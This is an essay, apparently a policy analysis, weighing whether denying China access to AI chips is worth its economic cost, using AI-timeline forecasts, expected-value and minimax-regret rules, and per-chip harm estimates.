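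Δp changes sign at a yearly arrival chance of about 11%. To cover its cost, denial needs a yearly arrival chance of about 21% if C is $50 billion and about 39% if C is $90 billion. If C is $300 billion, denial can't cover its cost at any arrival chance, because Δp never exceeds two percentage points.

The six-year window is a guess about how long China will need to build a strong chip industry. With a ten-year window and a 5% yearly chance of arrival, Δp would be −0.4 points. Δp would reach zero only if the window were about thirteen and a half years.

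Chipmaking machines are probably the main limit on China's progress. Low, Turner and Dean (2026) note in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* that each of ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines has more than 100,000 components and that the company relies on 5,100 suppliers. TrendForce (2026) reports that the bank UBS thinks China is unlikely to have such a machine within a decade but will have the older deep-ultraviolet kind much sooner. China could therefore be able to make many mediocre chips long before it can make the best ones. The window would then be longer than six years if decisive AI needed the best chips, but not if large numbers of weaker ones were enough.

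Denial may also come too late. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on an effective altruism forum, argues that chip policy can't help if powerful AI is close, and that if it is far off, success will depend on using AI well rather than on making chips. After discussion with readers, the author conceded that export controls probably would matter. But the point about delay is sound, since a buyer has to install chips and train a model on them before the chips affect anything.

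Suppose a change in policy doesn't affect the risk if decisive AI arrives in the first year. With a 25% yearly chance of arrival, Δp then falls from 1.3 to 0.8 points, which is no longer enough to justify a cost of $50 billion. A higher yearly chance strengthens the case for denial only up to about 39%, where Δp peaks at just 1.01 points. Beyond that, Δp falls because more of the probability is in the first year.

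### What forecasters expect

Forecasters disagree enough that Δp could be positive or negative. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, expects powerful AI soon. It forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), from April 2026, gives Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast as mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's as mid-2030.

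By August they preferred a new method, which extrapolates from how much AI speeds up programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives Kokotajlo's estimates for a simple version. He thinks AI already makes programming twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it, and that this gain doubles every five months. An automated coder would need a speed-up of 20, or a gain of 19. Reaching that takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which points to May 2028.

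The result depends on the starting point, which is hard to measure. The research organisation METR found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but thought its method understated the true figure. Starting from 1.2, the same calculation gives 33 months. Two other methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on the length of the tasks AI can complete, give dates similar to those from the coding speed-up. The agreement is encouraging, but Lifland and colleagues acknowledge they may have chosen inputs that confirmed what they already believed.

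Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. This implies a yearly chance of about 24% until 2030 and 13% after that, which adds up to about 72% within six years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveys a panel of AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, gives much later dates. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the expert gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. The overall chance by 2039 is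 then 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%, which works out at about 1.7% a year, or 10% within six years.

The table applies these forecasts to the example, with C at $50 billion. It treats each milestone as decisive AI, counts six years from each forecast and, except for Halstead, assumes a constant yearly chance.

| Forecast | Arrival within six years | Δp, in points | Net benefit of denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | 84% | +1.4 | +$19 billion |
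| Halstead, August 2026 | 72% | +0.9 | −$6 billion |
| Lifland, April 2026 | 62% | +0.5 | −$25 billion |
| Forecasting Research Institute's median expert | 10% | −1.6 | −$130 billion |

Kokotajlo and Lifland build their model together, but denial is worth its economic cost under Kokotajlo's median forecast and not under Lifland's. Their disagreement seems persistent. A reader pointed out in the comments on Lifland and colleagues' August post that their forecasts had not moved closer together, and Lifland agreed that this was "somewhat concerning".

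Neither milestone exactly marks the arrival of AI that decides a strategic contest. An automated coder could come some time earlier, which would make the first three rows too favourable to denial. The last row may be too unfavourable, since an AI system could be decisive in cyberwar without matching good lawyers and accountants. The institute's panel has also underestimated AI before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that models' test results outpaced most panelists' near-term forecasts.

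Claims that progress has stalled deserve similar caution. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) supported looser controls in February because AI progress seemed to have stalled. Two months later, Britain's AI Security Institute saw some of the largest jumps in AI cyber skill it had ever recorded. Loosening would still make sense if decisive AI were far off, but Brookings' evidence that it is far off is out of date.

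The arrival date is also partly a political choice. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, but the group proposes delaying superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). If governments adopted that plan, decisive AI would arrive outside the six-year window and denial would raise the risk in this example, unless the plan also limited China's chip industry. Someone who wants both a long pause and a chip ban therefore needs a reason to think that China would still be short of chips when the pause ends.

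### Why a larger loss doesn't settle the question

A larger L makes C less important, but it also magnifies the harm if Δp is negative. With C still at $50 billion, the net benefit of denial is:

| Illustrative L | 25% yearly chance of arrival | 5% yearly chance | Chance of early arrival needed for denial to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | −$37 billion | −$59 billion | Denial can't pay |
| $5 trillion | +$14 billion | −$97 billion | 75% |
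| $50 trillion | +$594 billion | −$520 billion | 52.5% |

When L is $1 trillion, a two-percentage-point reduction in risk is worth only $20 billion, so denial isn't worth $50 billion even if decisive AI is sure to arrive early. When L is $50 trillion, the $50 billion matters little, and the answer depends almost entirely on whether denial lowers or raises the risk (the sign of Δp). The required chance of early arrival falls as L grows, but never below 50%, because below that point denial makes the loss more likely. Two people can therefore disagree more strongly about denial when both think parity would be a catastrophe than when both think it would be a nuisance.

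So far the example counts a loss in 2050 as heavily as a loss in 2028. Governments normally discount later costs, which helps the case for denial because the harm from denial comes later than the benefit. With a 5% yearly chance of arrival and a 3% discount rate, the effect on risk is worth about −$14 billion today instead of −$47 billion. At an 8% discount rate it is slightly positive, but that is a rate for business investments. Applied to a strategic loss, it would make losing a war in 30 years matter only a tenth as much as losing one now.

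### Two rules for deciding

With L at $5 trillion and C at $50 billion, the net value of denial depends on when decisive AI arrives. If it arrives early, denial prevents $100 billion of expected loss and costs $50 billion, for a net gain of $50 billion. If it arrives late, denial adds $100 billion of expected loss and still costs $50 billion, for a net loss of $150 billion.

The expected-value rule favours denial when

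50q − 150(1 − q) > 0

This holds when the probability q is above 75%, but forecasts of q range from 10% to 84%.

Minimax regret is a rule for people who don't trust any of the probabilities. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice would have been. For each policy, the decision-maker finds the largest regret it could cause, then picks the policy with the smallest such regret.

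| Illustrative regret | Decisive AI arrives early | Decisive AI arrives late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny | $0 | $150 billion | $150 billion |
| Sell | $50 billion | $0 | $50 billion |

Selling has the smaller maximum regret, so minimax regret favours selling. Although the rule doesn't ask for probabilities, with two policies and two cases it always gives the same verdict as an expected-value calculation that treats the cases as equally likely. Someone who is confident that decisive AI is close would be ignoring useful information by following the rule.

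The choice under minimax regret also depends on the inputs. If denial lowered the early risk by four points and raised the late risk by only one, it would gain $150 billion in the early case and lose $100 billion in the late one, so denial would be the minimax-regret choice. In general, this is true only if the cut in early risk exceeds the rise in late risk by more than 2C ÷ L, which is two points here.

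A further weakness is that the regrets in the table are averages over whether the strategic loss occurs, while an official looking back will regret what actually happened. If selling led to a loss that denial would have prevented, the regret is $4.95 trillion. If denial led to a loss that selling would have prevented, it is $5.05 trillion. The rule still favours selling, but by a margin that is tiny compared with the loss. If the official thinks denial could never cause a loss, the second case disappears and the rule favours denial, however unlikely the first case is. The result therefore depends on which possibilities the official lists, much as the other rule's result depends on probabilities.

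C may also differ between the two cases, since slow AI progress could cause the slump in chip demand that makes denial expensive. Suppose C is $50 billion in the early case but $150 billion in the late one. Denial then loses $250 billion in the late case, and its expected value is positive only if the chance of early arrival is above 83%.

Uncertainties other than timing also matter. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) ask whether AI will accelerate towards superintelligence or level off, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is really racing for the frontier. Two possible answers to each question make eight possible worlds. If copying is easy, denial might lower the early risk by only half a percentage point. That is worth $25 billion, so denial costing $50 billion would lose money even if decisive AI arrived next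 year. According to a summary by the Mexican university UDLAP, Sullivan and Feldman advise governments to plan for the most likely world but test their policies against more dangerous ones.

### What each side could not undo

Both policies can do damage that a later government can't reverse. The United States can't take back a chip once it is running in a Chinese data centre, but the chip loses value over time. If the speed of new chips keeps doubling every 1.4 years, then in six years a chip sold today will be about 5% as fast as a new one. A Chinese chip industry lasts much longer, because its factories can add machines and its engineers keep what they have learned.

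Selling therefore looks like the easier mistake to correct, but only if nothing decisive happens while the chips are still useful. A Chinese laboratory can use them to train a model or discover a better training method, and it would still have either one after the chips wear out.

Some of the damage from denial has already happened. In an earlier invented example, denial added 30 units to China's chip production in 2030, but lifting it in 2026 would have prevented only five of them. If continuing denial now causes only a sixth of the original late harm, it raises the late risk by a third of a point instead of two. At a cost of $50 billion, denial is then worthwhile if the chance of early arrival is above 57%, instead of 75%. Halstead's and Lifland's forecasts are both above the new threshold but not the old one.

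Beijing's limits on imports reduce both the benefit and the cost of denial. If the harm from denial under late arrival shrinks in the same proportion as the benefit under early arrival, the chance of early arrival needed to justify denial stays the same, but the choice matters much less.

### The value of waiting

A government that expects to learn more soon may do best by avoiding a permanent commitment. Suppose there is a 50% chance that decisive AI will arrive early. Compared with the baseline of selling access for six years, denying it for six years loses $50 billion on average. Suppose also that the government will know for certain after one year whether decisive AI will arrive early, and that each policy has a sixth of its six-year effect each year.

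If it denies access in the first year and lifts the ban in the late case, it gains $50 billion in the early case and loses $25 billion in the late one, an average gain of $12.5 billion. If it sells in the first year and imposes a ban in the early case, it gains about $42 billion in the early case and nothing in the late one, an average gain of about $21 billion. Both plans are better than a permanent policy, and selling first is better than denying first.

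That ranking depends on how quickly the harm from selling builds up. If the first year of sales gave away half the benefit of denial instead of a sixth, the two plans would be equally good. If it gave away more than half, the government should deny first. Chip sales could well do most of their harm early, since an imported chip is most useful when it is new.

Waiting a year would bring useful information, but not certainty. In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute this partly to newly tested models and partly to changes in how METR measured them. Waiting for better evidence is worthwhile because forecasts can move by a year and a half in three months, but they could also move back in the next few months.

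If Chinese companies expect the ban to return, they will keep moving to Huawei during the year of sales, so that year will prevent less of the late harm than the example assumes. The London think tank Chatham House says in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) that erratic American policy has already led to "the worst of both worlds". ICLE wants controls that can adapt, with regular reviews and clear measures of success. Announcing those measures in advance would let the government respond to evidence while giving buyers less reason to fear a sudden ban.

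### The harm done by one chip

The same method can estimate the expected harm from each chip sold. Suppose selling China a million chips raises the probability of a strategic loss by 0.1 percentage points, spread evenly over the chips. The expected harm is 0.001 × $5 trillion = $5 billion, or $5,000 a chip. The 25 per cent duty on a $30,000 chip is $7,500, which more than covers the harm. The duty would fall short if a million chips added more than 0.15 percentage points of risk, or if L were above $7.5 trillion.

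This figure fits the rest of the example. At $30,000 a chip, $50 billion of sales a year comes to ten million chips over six years. If they add one point of risk in total, each million adds 0.1 point. The forecasts imply different amounts:

- On Kokotajlo's median, the harm is about $6,900 a chip.
- On Lifland's median, it is about $2,500.
- On the Forecasting Research Institute's median, it is about −$8,000. Each sale would make a strategic loss less likely, so the United States should subsidise sales instead of taxing them.

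The duty exceeds the harm on all three only because L is $5 trillion. If L were $50 trillion, the harm on Kokotajlo's median would be about $69,000 a chip, more than twice the price.

The country doesn't necessarily gain from the sale even if the duty exceeds the harm. If Nvidia pays the duty out of its own price, the country gains only the extra profit from having a Chinese customer. Nvidia makes about $22,500 on each chip before other expenses, and it would have had a 78% chance of selling the chip to someone else. The sale to China therefore adds about $5,000, which only just offsets the $5,000 of harm. If the Chinese buyer pays the duty on top of the price, the country gains $12,500 and the sale is clearly worthwhile.

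An average can also hide large differences between chips. If the harm per chip rises steadily from almost nothing, and a million chips together still add 0.1 point, the last chip does $10,000 of harm. A flat duty of $7,500 is then too high for the first 750,000 chips and too low for the rest.
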